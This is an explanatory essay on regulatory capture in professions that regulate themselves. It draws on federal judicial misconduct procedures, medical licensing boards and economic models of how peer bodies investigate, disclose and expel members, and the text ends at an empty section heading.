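# Self-regulation and capture when regulators belong to the profession they oversee

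## What it means for a profession to regulate itself, and what counts as capture

In peer regulation, the people who judge conduct belong to the same profession or industry as the people they judge. American federal judges discipline one another, doctors hold most of the seats on the boards that license doctors, and companies that develop the most capable AI models have begun to propose something similar for themselves. The usual objection is that such a body will end up serving the interests of the people it oversees. Economists and political scientists call that outcome capture, though they disagree about how much evidence is needed to prove it.

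A complaint from the federal courts illustrates self-regulation. In February 2000, a district judge in California took over a bankruptcy case that nobody had assigned to him. The debtor was a woman whose probation he was personally supervising. A state court had just ordered her out of a house that belonged to her estranged husband's family. Twelve days after taking the case, the judge blocked the eviction without giving the owners notice or reasons. When their lawyer asked for reasons at a hearing the next year, he answered, "Just because I said it, Counsel." She lived in the house rent-free for about twenty-two months.

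An appeals court held in 2002 that the judge had abused his discretion, and in 2003 a lawyer filed a misconduct complaint against him. The chief judge of the circuit dismissed it. The circuit's ten-judge judicial council sent it back to her, and she dismissed it again. The council upheld the second dismissal in September 2005. In the Ninth Circuit's *In Re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct* (2005), the council found no merit in the complaint's hint of a romantic motive. On the remaining allegations, the judge had written through his lawyers that explaining his orders would have prevented "misunderstandings", and the majority accepted this as adequate correction.

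Three of the ten judges dissented, one of them only in part. Alex Kozinski thought the misconduct was clear. He wrote that a judge reviewing a colleague's conduct empathises with him, having perhaps done or been tempted to do something similar, and dreads meeting him afterwards at a judicial conference. The majority disagreed, writing that deciding such complaints takes no special courage and that a judge whose personal ties get in the way must step aside.

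The complainant then asked a national committee of judges to review the case. Sloviter (2006), in *Opinion of the Committee to Review Circuit Council Conduct and Disability Orders*, wrote for three of its five members that the committee had no power to do so. The statute allows national review only after a chief judge has appointed a special committee to investigate, and this chief judge had not appointed one. Sloviter conceded that a chief judge could avoid review by not making the appointment. Ralph Winter, dissenting, replied that the public could have no confidence in a procedure that lets those closest to an accused colleague dismiss a complaint and block final review at the same time.

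### Members, lay members and backstops

Every decision-maker in that chain was a federal judge. Kozinski noted that among American judges this is true only of federal judges, since the state bodies that discipline judges also include lawyers or members of the public. A lay member of a disciplinary body is one who does not belong to the profession it oversees, and a body with lay members is called a mixed body. Lay members' influence varies widely among mixed bodies. For example, two lay members on a board of twelve can do little more than watch and object.

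A backstop is an outside authority that can investigate or punish when the peer body does not. Either kind of body may have a strong backstop or none. For federal judges the backstop is Congress, which can impeach a judge and can also take discipline away from the councils, as Kozinski warned his colleagues it might. But Congress seldom acts on a single case because impeachment is cumbersome, which is largely why it gave the councils the job in 1980. The national committee that turned the complainant away is not a backstop, because its members are judges too.

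### Why let peers judge, and why not

The usual argument for regulation by peers is that they have the expertise. According to *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009), when American health insurers began to second-guess doctors' treatment decisions, state medical boards were the only agencies able to investigate the quality of those decisions. Peers can also get information more easily. An outside regulator often has to rely on the firms it oversees for facts it may be unable to check, and that dependence can lead to capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), a study of American bank regulators, cites earlier legal scholarship on this danger. Replacing peers with outsiders therefore does not remove the profession's influence, and may only change how it reaches the regulator.

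Members of a profession may cooperate more readily with regulators who belong to it. Kwak reports experiments in which people trusted members of their own group more, and dealt with them more honestly, even when the experimenters had formed the groups arbitrarily. Swiss officer trainees treated members of their own platoons this way. Kwak uses these results to explain why regulators become lenient, but they also support the case for self-regulation, because an accused surgeon might tell another surgeon what he would keep from an outside inspector.

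Another argument for self-regulation is independence from politicians. Congress let judges discipline each other because it feared that discipline by another branch would harm judicial independence. A more practical version of the argument applies to doctors. Law and Hansen point out that a legislator who takes campaign money from organised medicine may prefer weak enforcement. A board under that legislator's control could therefore be more lenient than one that answers to nobody. Their data give this some support, since boards that were organisationally independent of state government disciplined doctors more often between 1993 and 2003.

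The first thing that works against all this is the sympathy that Kozinski described. Panel members may also fear retaliation, because the accused may sit on a later panel or control referrals and appointments that they want. Members of the profession also share a financial interest, since they live off the same fees and gain when fewer people may charge them or when the rules cost less to follow.

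Shared reputation is the public standing of a whole group, which one member's misconduct can damage for all. To protect that reputation, a profession might expel an offender or bury the complaint, and economists have built formal models of this choice.

### What counts as capture

The modern idea of capture goes back to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his paper. In his account, an industry mostly wants the state to give it control over entry, because a cash subsidy would attract newcomers who take a share of it. An occupational licence is a barrier to entry because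 practising without one is a crime.

Stigler tested the licensing claim on eleven occupations by checking whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger or more concentrated in cities, since both should give it political weight. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he said himself that the results were not robust. Even stronger results would have shown only that politically powerful occupations get licensed sooner, not whether their customers are worse off as a result.

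That gap is the main complaint of Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it, and since every rule benefits somebody, a search for winners is almost sure to succeed. They define capture more narrowly. Regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply

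- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn,
- a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and
- action and intent by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The requirement to define the public interest is the difficult one. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. The bankruptcy complaint meets this requirement reasonably well, because the 1980 Act forbids a chief judge to make findings of fact on matters reasonably in dispute, and Winter thought this chief judge had made some. But Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because it is a single case and nothing in it suggests that judges as a group set out to bend the rules.

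Requiring proof of intent is a poor fit for a body of peers, because a panel of doctors doesn't need to be lobbied to see things as doctors do. A more suitable definition keeps the requirements of repetition and harm but puts less emphasis on motive. Capture is then the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated group, through that group's own influence. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test because they think people diagnose capture far too often, and removing intent makes that easier. It therefore becomes more important to show that the group's influence, rather than a lack of money or a bad statute, produced the result.

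Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, so a board can be too lenient with its members and still be worth having. They call it strong when abolishing or replacing the whole arrangement would serve the public better.

Cultural capture works through shared training, status and outlook, without bribes or threats. According to Kwak, regulators lean towards people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people in their social networks. His example of the first comes from a visit by staff of a new consumer protection agency to a large bank in 2010. When a bank executive mistook someone there for a visitor, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the bank's existing federal regulator.

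Bank regulators drift into that position over years, whereas members of a profession start there because they went to the same schools and conferences. This makes cultural capture the most plausible kind in peer bodies, but also the hardest to establish. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided an outcome, because people always have other reasons for their beliefs. Carpenter and Moss apply the same three tests to it as to any other kind. Kwak replies that ignoring it would leave regulators guarded only against bribery. That seems a good reason to take precautions, but it does not help anyone show that capture has happened.

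Capture can also take two different forms. Stigler had in mind rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss describe corrosive capture, in which rules or their enforcement grow weaker than the statute or the public interest requires. In a peer body this means leniency towards members. One board can do both at once. Law and Hansen write that American medical boards mainly guarded entry to the profession for much of their history, and that in the mid-1960s they disciplined about 0.06 per cent of licensed doctors a year. Strict entry rules are thus poor evidence that a board is strict with its members. A burst of penalties is also weak evidence against capture if they fall mainly on practitioners who undercut their colleagues.

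### Why a low sanction rate proves little

Critics most often cite the sanction rate, the share of complaints that end in a formal penalty or of practitioners who receive one. The rate is usually low, which is consistent with almost any explanation.

The share of complaints that end in punishment does not by itself show how strict a regulator is, because many complaints are baseless and others are really appeals. A litigant who loses may accuse the judge of bias when his grievance is the ruling. The federal statute lets a chief judge dismiss a complaint that is directly related to the merits of a decision, since higher courts exist to correct those. Suppose two bodies each receive 1,000 complaints and punish 20 people, a rate of 2 per cent. If 25 of the complaints to the first body had substance, it is fairly strict, but if 400 of the complaints to the second did, it is far too lenient.

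Complaint counts can also err in the opposite direction, because most injured people never complain. Law and Hansen cite a study of 51 New York hospitals in 1984 that found injuries from medical negligence in about one per cent of discharges. Fewer than two per cent of those patients filed a malpractice claim, so a regulator could punish every offender in its files and still miss nearly all the others. A regulator may also punish few people because it has few investigators. Law and Hansen found that boards with more staff disciplined more doctors, so some of what looks like favouritism may result from a shortage of money. The profession might be underfunding its regulator deliberately, but that would need separate proof.

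### Better evidence

The most direct remedy is to have outsiders reopen closed files and judge the same conduct again. Something close to this happened to the bankruptcy complaint, which was against a Judge Real. In 2004 Chief Justice William Rehnquist, partly in response to complaints from Congress, created a committee under Justice Stephen Breyer to study how the 1980 Act was working. According to the ABA Journal's *Real Trouble*, the committee thought the law mostly effective but found significant shortcomings in high-profile matters. It described one case without names that was recognisably Real's, and called the handling "inconsistent with the law". A second complaint, about Real's answers to the first, did lead to a special committee and, in January 2008, a public reprimand. The Breyer committee's members were hardly outsiders to the judiciary, which if anything makes their criticism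 more convincing and their general reassurance less so. Reviewing closed files is also limited by what the first investigators chose to collect.

Researchers can also compare bodies with different membership. Law and Hansen followed 65 medical boards at four dates between 1993 and 2003 and tested whether a board's disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors changed when its membership changed. This design removes the effect of fixed differences between states, such as a more litigious public. Larger boards took disciplinary action at higher rates, but the share of members who were not doctors made no apparent difference. That finding is evidence against the view that lay members make boards less lenient, but it is not decisive. Boards whose membership stayed the same provide no evidence about the effect of membership in this design, and the study counts penalties without checking how many doctors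 deserved one.

Outcomes can also be compared before and after a reform, though the results are usually harder to interpret. American medical boards gained money, investigators and lay members from the 1980s onwards, and by the mid-1990s the rate of discipline had risen eight-fold. That increase is too large to be explained by doctors behaving worse. But malpractice insurance crises, consumer groups, a hostile press and the rise of managed care arrived in the same years, so the comparison cannot show how much each development contributed.

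Internal documents are the best evidence of intent, but people often infer too much from them. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome, not evidence of what the commission went on to do. Kozinski's dissent has a similar weakness. It is good evidence from an insider that judges sympathize with the colleagues they judge, but it cannot show that sympathy decided the votes of the judges who disagreed with him, and they denied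 that it had.

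## When a body of peers will punish a member

Economists who model peer regulation usually leave out the sympathy that Kozinski described. They ask what a body would do if it cared only about its members' income. Such a body would still punish members sometimes, and the models are useful mainly for working out when.

### How often to investigate

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) modelled a self-regulatory organisation, a private body such as the New York Stock Exchange that writes and enforces rules for its members and is usually funded by them. In the model, the organisation's only aim is its members' welfare. It first sets how likely a member is to be investigated for fraud and what penalties will apply. Members take this policy as given and compete for customers by offering the best terms they can.

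Such a body investigates less often than customers would choose. DeMarzo and colleagues call this infrequent investigation lax, so a body could be lax even if it threatens ruinous penalties.

Members gain from this even though competition would normally pass any savings on to customers, probably because a customer who cannot count on investigations has to pay a member well enough to make honesty worth his while. A rival who offered to work for less would seem more tempted to steal. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives substantial market power to people who would otherwise be competing.

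A profession can also gain market power by limiting its own numbers, the subject of *The self-regulating profession* (Shaked and Sutton, 1981). Turning applicants away is a safer way to do this than expelling members. Each expulsion removes a competitor, but striking off one doctor among many thousands barely changes what the others can charge, and the publicity may hurt them all.

In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, the body investigates more when the government might step in, but only just enough to keep the government out. If it judges this correctly, the government never has to act. A government regulator that has never brought a case may therefore be working well, or it may be so weak that the body ignores it. An observer cannot tell which until the threat changes. The body also has little to pre-empt if the legislature underfunds the government's inspectors.

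*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) tested this model in the laboratory. The results matched its predictions, including that government oversight can largely offset the members' market power even when the government is the less efficient investigator. Because laboratory subjects respond to payoffs that the experimenters set, the test cannot show that real bodies put their members' income first. Van Koten (2015), in *Self-regulatory organizations under the shadow of governmental oversight*, describes real bodies' record in curbing market abuse as mixed.

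More investigation does not always help customers either. Customers can punish a member by taking their business elsewhere when results are poor, though this sometimes hurts an honest member who was unlucky. An investigation costs more but penalises only those it finds guilty. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that investigations by a members' body can crowd out customers' own penalties, leaving members better off and customers worse off.

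### Whether to disclose an offence

If an investigation finds an offence, the body has to decide whether to make it public. Suppose, using invented figures, that exposing the offence damages the profession's reputation by R = 10. If the body hides the offence, outsiders later find out with probability p. The damage is then L = 40, because the profession has both an offence and a cover-up to explain.

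The body therefore expects to lose p × L if it hides the offence. It exposes the offence only if p × L is greater than R, which requires p to be above 10/40, or 0.25.

| Situation (illustrative) | p | R | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little outside scrutiny | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | Hide |
| A backstop raises p | 0.3 | 10 | 12 | Expose |
| Same backstop, exposure costs more | 0.3 | 15 | 12 | Hide |

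A backstop that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the body's decision, although outsiders would still miss most of what it hid. Raising p only to 0.2 would not change the decision. If the body knows of 100 such offences, the public hears of about ten when p is 0.1 and all 100 when p is 0.3, so misconduct would appear to have grown tenfold even though members were offending no more than before.

In the last row of the table, R is higher, which might happen because newspapers have begun to treat each offence as typical of the profession. This raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.375, so a backstop that used to be sufficient no longer is. Public anger at a profession can therefore make its disciplinary body more secretive, unless the anger also raises L or p.

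The threshold depends on the ratio of R to L, so a body won't necessarily be most open about the worst offences. If a grave offence has R = 30 and L = 80, its threshold is 0.375. With p at 0.3, the body would hide that offence but expose an ordinary one whose threshold is below 0.3. In practice, grave offences often leave victims who complain, which raises p.

The example depends on the body losing more from a leaked cover-up than from a confession. Núñez Errázuriz (2000), in *A repeated game of self regulation*, assumed that it does not. In his model, consumers cannot observe fraud or how much effort the body puts into supervision. They see only whether a fraud has come to light, and if one has, they cut their spending by the same amount whether the body confessed or the news leaked. L then equals R, and a body that hides an offence might escape the loss altogether, so concealment is always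 its best choice unless a leak is certain. Openness can be the better choice only if somebody punishes the cover-up separately.

### Whether to supervise at all

A body that intends to hide what it finds still has to decide how hard to look. Núñez Errázuriz derived the condition under which it will pay for careful supervision. Let c be the extra cost of careful supervision in each period, and G the income per period that consumers withdraw after an exposure. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the body gives to the next period's income relative to this one's. The probability p is now the chance that a fraud leaks out once the body has discovered it. Finally, q_low and q_high are the chances that the body discovers fraud in a given period under careless and under careful supervision. The body chooses careful supervision only if

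c < G × δp(q_low − q_high) / [1 − δ(1 − p × q_low)].

If nothing leaks, p is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the body spends nothing on supervision. The right-hand side is positive only if q_low is larger than q_high, so the body will supervise carefully only if doing so leads to fewer discoveries. That can happen if members who know they are being watched cheat much less. If they cheat only slightly less, a body that looks harder finds more fraud, more of it leaks, and the body is worse off than if it had not looked.

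Meeting the condition does not guarantee good supervision. If consumers already expect the worst and pay accordingly, the body has no extra income to protect, and careless supervision confirms their expectations.

A body in this position would gain if consumers believed its promise to hide nothing, because they would pay more for a service they trusted. But they have no reason to believe it, since the body would still do better by hiding any fraud it found. The body could make the promise believable by opening its files to a public agency. Núñez Errázuriz concludes that a self-interested body might want such an inspector, so inviting outsiders to inspect is weak evidence of public spirit.

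Núñez Errázuriz distinguishes an inspector who reads the body's files from one who checks the members directly. Reading the files raises p, which leads the body to supervise more carefully, provided that careful supervision reduces discoveries. Direct checks always reduce fraud if the body had not been supervising its members. If it had, they may lead it to supervise less, because members already deterred by the state respond less to their own body. He thinks it possible but unlikely that fraud would rise overall.

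Members may also bribe the body to keep quiet when it catches them committing fraud. In *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción*, a related model that allows such bribes, the likelier outcome is more fraud than without bribery, along with concealment and impunity. Even a corrupt body could be better than none, because a member who has to bribe it keeps less of what he stole.

### How the public reads a disclosure

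Exposing misconduct may not harm the profession. People who learn that a medical board has struck off a surgeon may think better of the board, in which case R is negative and the board has good reason to tell them. They may also conclude that bad surgeons are common. Núñez modelled this ambiguity in 2001 and 2007. *A model of self-regulation* (2001) found that self-regulators have little incentive to monitor quality or expose fraud, though adding public regulation could strengthen that incentive.

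In *Does self-regulation work?*, Lima and Núñez (2015) set out a simpler model. A body is either vigilant, with little fraud among its members, or lax, with a lot, and the public doesn't know which. A vigilant body looks harder but has less to find, so either kind might detect fraud more often.

Suppose vigilant and lax bodies are equally common, and that in a given period a vigilant one detects fraud with probability 0.8 and a lax one with probability 0.2. If both disclose what they find, four in five disclosures come from vigilant bodies. Disclosure then improves a body's reputation and silence damages it, so both kinds disclose. If the probabilities were swapped, four in five disclosures would come from lax bodies, and both kinds would do better to stay silent.

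Lima and Núñez tested this on 204 students in Chile. Some played organisations and could earn money when others judged them vigilant, while the rest played the public and could earn money by judging correctly. In most sessions, Lima and Núñez described the game as one about organisations whose members might provide poor service. In those sessions, when students knew that vigilant organisations detected more than lax ones, they disclosed 88 per cent of what they found. When they knew that lax organisations detected more, they disclosed 35 per cent, although the theory predicted that they would disclose nothing.

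Other students did not know which kind of regulator detected more, which is closer to the public's real position. In their first six rounds they disclosed 75 per cent of what they found, whichever kind in fact detected more. But the students playing the public disagreed about what a disclosure meant. Half took it as a sign of vigilance, and between 36 and 47 per cent as a sign of laxity. Lima and Núñez infer that the reputational reward for openness is ambiguous and weak.

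Nobody in the game could discover a hidden offence, so a student who hid one risked only being suspected for staying silent. The percentages therefore can't show how often a real board would disclose an offence. But they suggest that a body's openness depends partly on what the public believes about such bodies in general, which no single body controls.

### Shared reputation and expulsion

A shared reputation can also give a group a reason to expel offenders. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, working paper 1993, journal version 1996) explains how this works in a workers' cooperative. Tirole thought the analysis applied equally well to any group that chooses its members and can freely exclude them.

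Customers know the average quality of what the firm has produced, but not who made which item, so they pay the same price for everyone's work. Some workers always do good work, some never do, and the rest are opportunists, who would like to save themselves the effort but might lose their jobs, because the firm sometimes finds out who has done bad work and dismisses them.

An opportunist does good work only if the job pays enough to be worth keeping. Jobs at a firm with a good reputation pay that much, so opportunists there do good work and the reputation survives. Customers pay little to a firm with a bad reputation, so its workers lose little if they are dismissed. Opportunists there shirk, which justifies the customers' low opinion. Both outcomes are possible even when the firms recruit from the same mix of people. The firm with the bad reputation also dismisses more workers, because more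 of them shirk, so a high rate of expulsion is poor evidence of high standards.

In Tirole's model, customers never see dismissals, so a dismissal does not embarrass the firm, and R from the worked example is zero. A profession that holds its disciplinary hearings in public incurs R every time, so it would probably prefer quiet resignations and private warnings. These may protect its reputation nearly as well as a public expulsion, but they leave past victims uninformed and let the offender start again somewhere else.

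A shared reputation can make a body strict or secretive, depending on what its members fear. They have reason to stop an offender if they mainly fear what he will do next, as nuclear operators fear another operator's accident, but they have reason to hide what he has already done if they mainly fear that it will become known. A body can do both by removing him without disclosing why.

A group's bad reputation can also outlast the members who earned it. In a version of the model about corruption, Tirole supposed that everyone cheats in one period because the gains are briefly very large. Their records are then spoiled, so they gain little by reforming. Newcomers have clean records, but outsiders cannot reliably tell them from older members and so distrust them too. Honesty would bring the newcomers nothing for several periods, so they also cheat. Under some conditions the group never recovers,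 even after everyone from the first period has gone.

A one-period crackdown fails for much the same reason, because outsiders need a longer run of good conduct before they trust anyone. Tirole called this an example, not a general result. If it does apply to professions, a disciplinary body that is strict for only a year after a scandal can expect little lasting benefit, and may conclude that strictness does not work.

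### What the models leave out

These models mostly treat the body as one person with one purpose. In practice several people decide, and they bear losses that the profession as a whole does not. Friendship with the accused makes exposure more painful for them. If it adds 5 to R in the worked example, the threshold rises to 0.375, and the backstop that sets p at 0.3 is no longer enough to make the panel expose the offence. Conscience has the opposite effect. If hiding an offence troubles the panel as much as a loss of 5, it will expose the offence whenever 40p + 5 is greater than 10, which means whenever p is above 0.125.

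Rivalry between members can help or harm discipline. A surgeon who would inherit a colleague's patients may be keen to report him whether or not he has done anything wrong. Nobody can reliably quantify friendship, conscience or rivalry, so a theorist can explain any decision afterwards by choosing numbers that fit it.

The claim that peers investigate less often than customers would choose is hard to test directly because nobody observes what customers would choose. Predictions about change are easier to check. If DeMarzo and colleagues are right, a peer body should investigate more when outside intervention becomes more likely, before any outsider acts, and less when the threat passes. Researchers can compare disciplinary records with the dates of bills and legislative hearings, though the scandals that prompt hearings also bring in more complaints.

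The disclosure threshold implies that a body should expose a larger share of the misconduct that outsiders would probably have found anyway, such as misconduct in open court, than of the misconduct known only to colleagues. To test this, a researcher would need access to the body's closed files and would have to compare cases with equally strong evidence, because misconduct in open court is also easier to prove.

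## Federal judges in the United States

The bankruptcy complaint followed a procedure that Congress created in the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. Congress left investigations to judges but prescribed what they must do at each stage, to limit what *Implementation of the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980* (Breyer, Barker and colleagues, 2006) calls "guild favoritism".

### From complaint to sanction

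Anyone may file a complaint about a federal judge with the clerk of the court of appeals for the circuit, or region, in which the judge sits. The complaint must allege a disability that prevents the judge from doing the job, or conduct "prejudicial to the effective and expeditious administration of the business of the courts". The clerk sends it to the circuit's chief judge and to the judge it concerns. The chief judge can also open a case without a complaint, for example after reading about possible misconduct in a newspaper.

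In most circuits, court staff analyse the complaint and often draft an order for the chief judge to consider. The chief judge may read the case record, question witnesses or ask the accused judge for a response, but may not settle facts that are reasonably in dispute. The chief judge can dismiss a complaint if

- the Act does not cover the alleged conduct,
- the complaint is directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling,
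- it is frivolous, has too little evidence to suggest misconduct, or makes claims that no investigation could establish, or
- it has no factual basis, or objective evidence conclusively refutes it.

The chief judge can also close a complaint without deciding whether it was justified if the accused judge has already corrected the problem or "intervening events" have made action unnecessary. The complainant can then petition the circuit's judicial council, a group of circuit and district judges led by the chief judge. If the council refuses the petition, the case normally ends.

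If the chief judge does not dismiss or close the complaint, a special committee investigates. The committee consists of the chief judge and equal numbers of circuit and district judges from the same circuit, and can issue subpoenas. It reports to the council, which can reprimand the judge publicly or privately, stop assigning the judge cases for a time, or ask the judge to retire. The judge or the complainant can then ask for review by the Judicial Conference, the national policy-making body of the federal courts. The Conference consists of the Chief Justice and 26 other judges, and leaves these reviews to a committee.

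How a complaint proceeds depends largely on whether the chief judge appoints a special committee. In 2024 and 2025, thirteen judges faced complaints over a letter about Columbia University and a related hiring boycott. Chief judges dismissed the complaints against twelve of them, according to the judiciary's official website (U.S. Courts, 2025). The complaint against the thirteenth, Stephen Vaden, went to a special committee, which heard argument in February 2025 and reported in March. The Seventh Circuit's council dismissed the complaint in April. The complainant appealed to the Judicial Conference, whose committee rejected the appeal that July, according to Law360's *Ethics Appeal Over Columbia Letter Nixed As Judge Joins USDA* (2025).

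None of these bodies can remove a judge who has life tenure. Under the Constitution, federal judges hold office "during good behaviour", which lawyers have traditionally taken to mean for life unless the House of Representatives impeaches them and the Senate convicts. The Judicial Conference can only advise the House that impeachment may be warranted. *Avoiding Judicial Discipline* (Martinez, 2020) reports that the House had impeached fifteen judges in its history and the Senate had convicted eight of them. Councils can, however, remove bankruptcy judges, who serve fixed terms.

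U.S. Courts' *Table S-22 Judicial Complaints* (2025) gives the latest annual figures.

| Year to 30 September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New complaints | 1,857 |
| Complaints that chief judges dismissed in whole or in part | 1,700 |
| Complaints closed because the judge had taken corrective action | 4 |
| Complaints closed because of intervening events | 8 |
| Complaints referred to a special committee | 3 |
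| Petitions for review that judicial councils denied | 644 |
| Petitions for review that judicial councils granted | 0 |
| Sanctions of any kind | 0 |

Some of these complaints came from the year before, so the rows do not all cover the same group. Chief judges opened only three of the 1,857 new cases themselves.

For the previous year, U.S. Courts' *Table S-22* (2025) shows three censures or reprimands and one request that a judge retire, all in the Ninth Circuit, among 1,596 closed complaints. One complaint can lead to several sanctions, so these four sanctions may concern fewer than four judges. U.S. Courts reports that chief judges closed 1,069 of the 1,596 complaints with no further review.

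### What the Breyer committee found in the files

The Breyer committee reread closed files to find out whether leniency explained the low sanction rate. It had already looked informally at cases that members of Congress had complained about. It thought judges might have mishandled some of them and wanted to know whether those cases were typical.

Chief judges and councils had resolved more than 2,000 complaints in the three years before the committee was appointed, too many for it to read, so its researchers drew a sample of 593. The sample included all the complaints most likely to have merit, such as those from lawyers, and a random selection of the others. The researchers also drew 100 complaints entirely at random, and searched five years of national and regional news for publicized cases, finding 17. In one of these, nobody had filed a complaint, but the chief judge arguably should have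 opened a case.

The committee wrote standards based on the Act and on earlier orders, and called the handling of a complaint "problematic" if it broke the Act's requirements. A chief judge who dismissed a complaint without adequate inquiry had made an error even if the complaint was baseless. For example, one complainant alleged that an intern had impersonated a judge on the bench. Because the complainant pointed to a tape recording and named witnesses, the committee thought the chief judge should have checked the allegation.

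The researchers identified 25 problematic cases among the 593, and the committee agreed with them on 20. Its members read the 100 random cases without staff comments and found errors in two. From these samples they estimated that judges mishandled 2 to 3 per cent of all complaints. They found errors in five of the 17 publicised cases, a rate of 29 per cent, which they considered far too high.

Most of the errors were failures to inquire properly before dismissing a complaint. The committee did not try to establish whether a proper inquiry would have changed the result. Its estimate therefore shows how often the judges handling complaints broke the procedure, but not how many accused judges escaped a deserved penalty.

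Five of the committee's six members were judges, and the sixth was the Chief Justice's administrative assistant. Breyer and two other members had been chief judges of their circuits, so they were assessing the kind of decisions they used to make. The staff also worked for the judiciary. Breyer and colleagues explain that the purpose was for judges to evaluate other judges' decisions, and others can use their published standards to question the result. But judges who share assumptions about how much inquiry a complaint deserves could agree with one another and still be too lenient. Having lawyers or members of state disciplinary bodies reread a sample would have tested this.

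### Why publicised cases went worse

The Breyer committee found that the judiciary handled publicised cases less well than others, although a peer body that cares about its reputation might be expected to take the most care when outsiders are watching. The committee suggested that publicised cases tend to be more complex and that chief judges see too few of them to learn how to handle them.

Complexity is a plausible explanation, but sympathy for colleagues could produce the same pattern. A chief judge can dismiss a prisoner's complaint about his sentence without straining any friendships, but a serious accusation against a colleague does strain them. Newspapers also tend to report the serious accusations. Complexity and sympathy would both lead to errors in the same cases, so the committee's figures cannot separate their effects.

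The way the cases came to light may also have raised the error rate. Some reached the newspapers or Congress partly because somebody thought judges had mishandled them, as happened with Judge Real. If mishandled cases are more likely to be publicised, the error rate will be higher among publicised cases than among equally serious cases that stayed private. The number of cases is also so small that one fewer error would have reduced the rate from 29 to 24 per cent.

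The judicial councils decided 644 petitions in 2025 and sent none back. If chief judges still mishandled 2 to 3 per cent of complaints that year, and the petitions were typical, then between 13 and 19 of the petitions concerned a mishandled complaint. Chief judges may have improved since 2006, when the Breyer committee recommended better training for them. If they have not, the councils are missing errors that a reviewer using the committee's standards would find.

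### The reply that most complaints attack rulings

The judiciary usually explains the low sanction rate by saying that most complaints come from people who lost in court and want the ruling changed. Official figures for 2025 are consistent with this. Litigants and prisoners made up nearly all the complainants, and chief judges cited a connection with the merits of a judge's decision as a reason for 1,454 of their 1,700 dismissals.

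Two sources support these reasons for dismissal, though critics could object that chief judges choose the reasons themselves. Writing for the watchdog group Fix the Court, Donahue (2026) accepts in *How Common Is It for Special Committee Members to Not Be Identified?* that 95 to 99 per cent of complaints are frivolous or fail to meet the criteria. The Breyer committee's rereading found few dismissals that broke the rules.

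Keeping rulings out of the disciplinary process helps protect judges' independence. *GOP Reps. Seek Probe Of Fla. Judge's Sanctions Order* (Bublé, 2026) reports that in October 2026 senior Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee asked the Judicial Conference to investigate a Florida judge over an order in a case about the leak of President Trump's tax returns. Whatever the merits of that request, judges would be less independent if politicians could use disciplinary complaints to punish decisions they disliked.

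The reply explains why there are so few sanctions, but it also makes the overall error rate less reassuring. A chief judge is very unlikely to mishandle a complaint that only says a ruling was mistaken. If most complaints are like that, the overall error rate will be low however badly judges handle the rest.

Suppose that 70 of the 593 sampled complaints had some substance and that all 20 errors fell among them. The error rate for complaints with substance would then be 29 per cent, the same as for the publicised cases. This is close to a worst case, because the errors also included the handling of complaints like the one about the intern. If 200 of the 593 had substance, the rate among them would be at most 10 per cent. The judiciary's defence therefore depends on how many complaints in the sample had substance.

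### Leaving before a finding

The Act applies only to current judges of the courts it covers, so a judge can end a case by leaving. Alex Kozinski, who wrote the dissent in the bankruptcy case, later faced a misconduct complaint and retired. The Second Circuit's council, which was handling the complaint, closed it in February 2018, citing intervening events. In April 2019 the same council closed complaints against Maryanne Trump Barry after she resigned. It explained that the Act exists to correct conditions that interfere with the courts' business, which a former judge can no longer create.

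Promotion to the Supreme Court can end misconduct complaints against a judge. The Tenth Circuit's council dismissed 83 complaints against Brett Kavanaugh in December 2018 because he had joined the Supreme Court, whose justices the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act does not cover. The Supreme Court adopted a written code of conduct for its justices in 2023 but created no body to enforce it. Impeachment therefore remains the only formal way to discipline them.

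One defence of this rule is that a resignation takes the judge off the bench for good, whereas a council can only ask a judge with life tenure to retire. A resignation also spares witnesses and saves the cost of an investigation. But nobody finds out whether the accusation was true, and Kavanaugh stayed on the bench because he was promoted.

Martinez points out that a resignation usually rules out impeachment too, because Congress generally drops the proceedings or never begins them once a judge has left. A judge who retires in time can also keep a pension that a Senate conviction would take away. She proposes that councils refer unfinished cases to Congress and to the state bars that license the judges as lawyers, or that Congress amend the Act to let councils finish their investigations.

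Such cases are rare in the official figures. Only eight complaints were closed because of intervening events in 2025, and not all of those events were necessarily resignations. But no judge was sanctioned that year, so even a few resignations could account for most of the judges who were at risk of a sanction. The figures also exclude judges who retire after a colleague privately encourages them to. Breyer and colleagues concluded that the judiciary dealt with difficult cases of misconduct and disability mainly through informal efforts. Some of those efforts probably work well, since an ailing judge may take advice from a friend more readily than from a committee, but outsiders have no record they can use to assess them.

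### Complaints that clerks do not make

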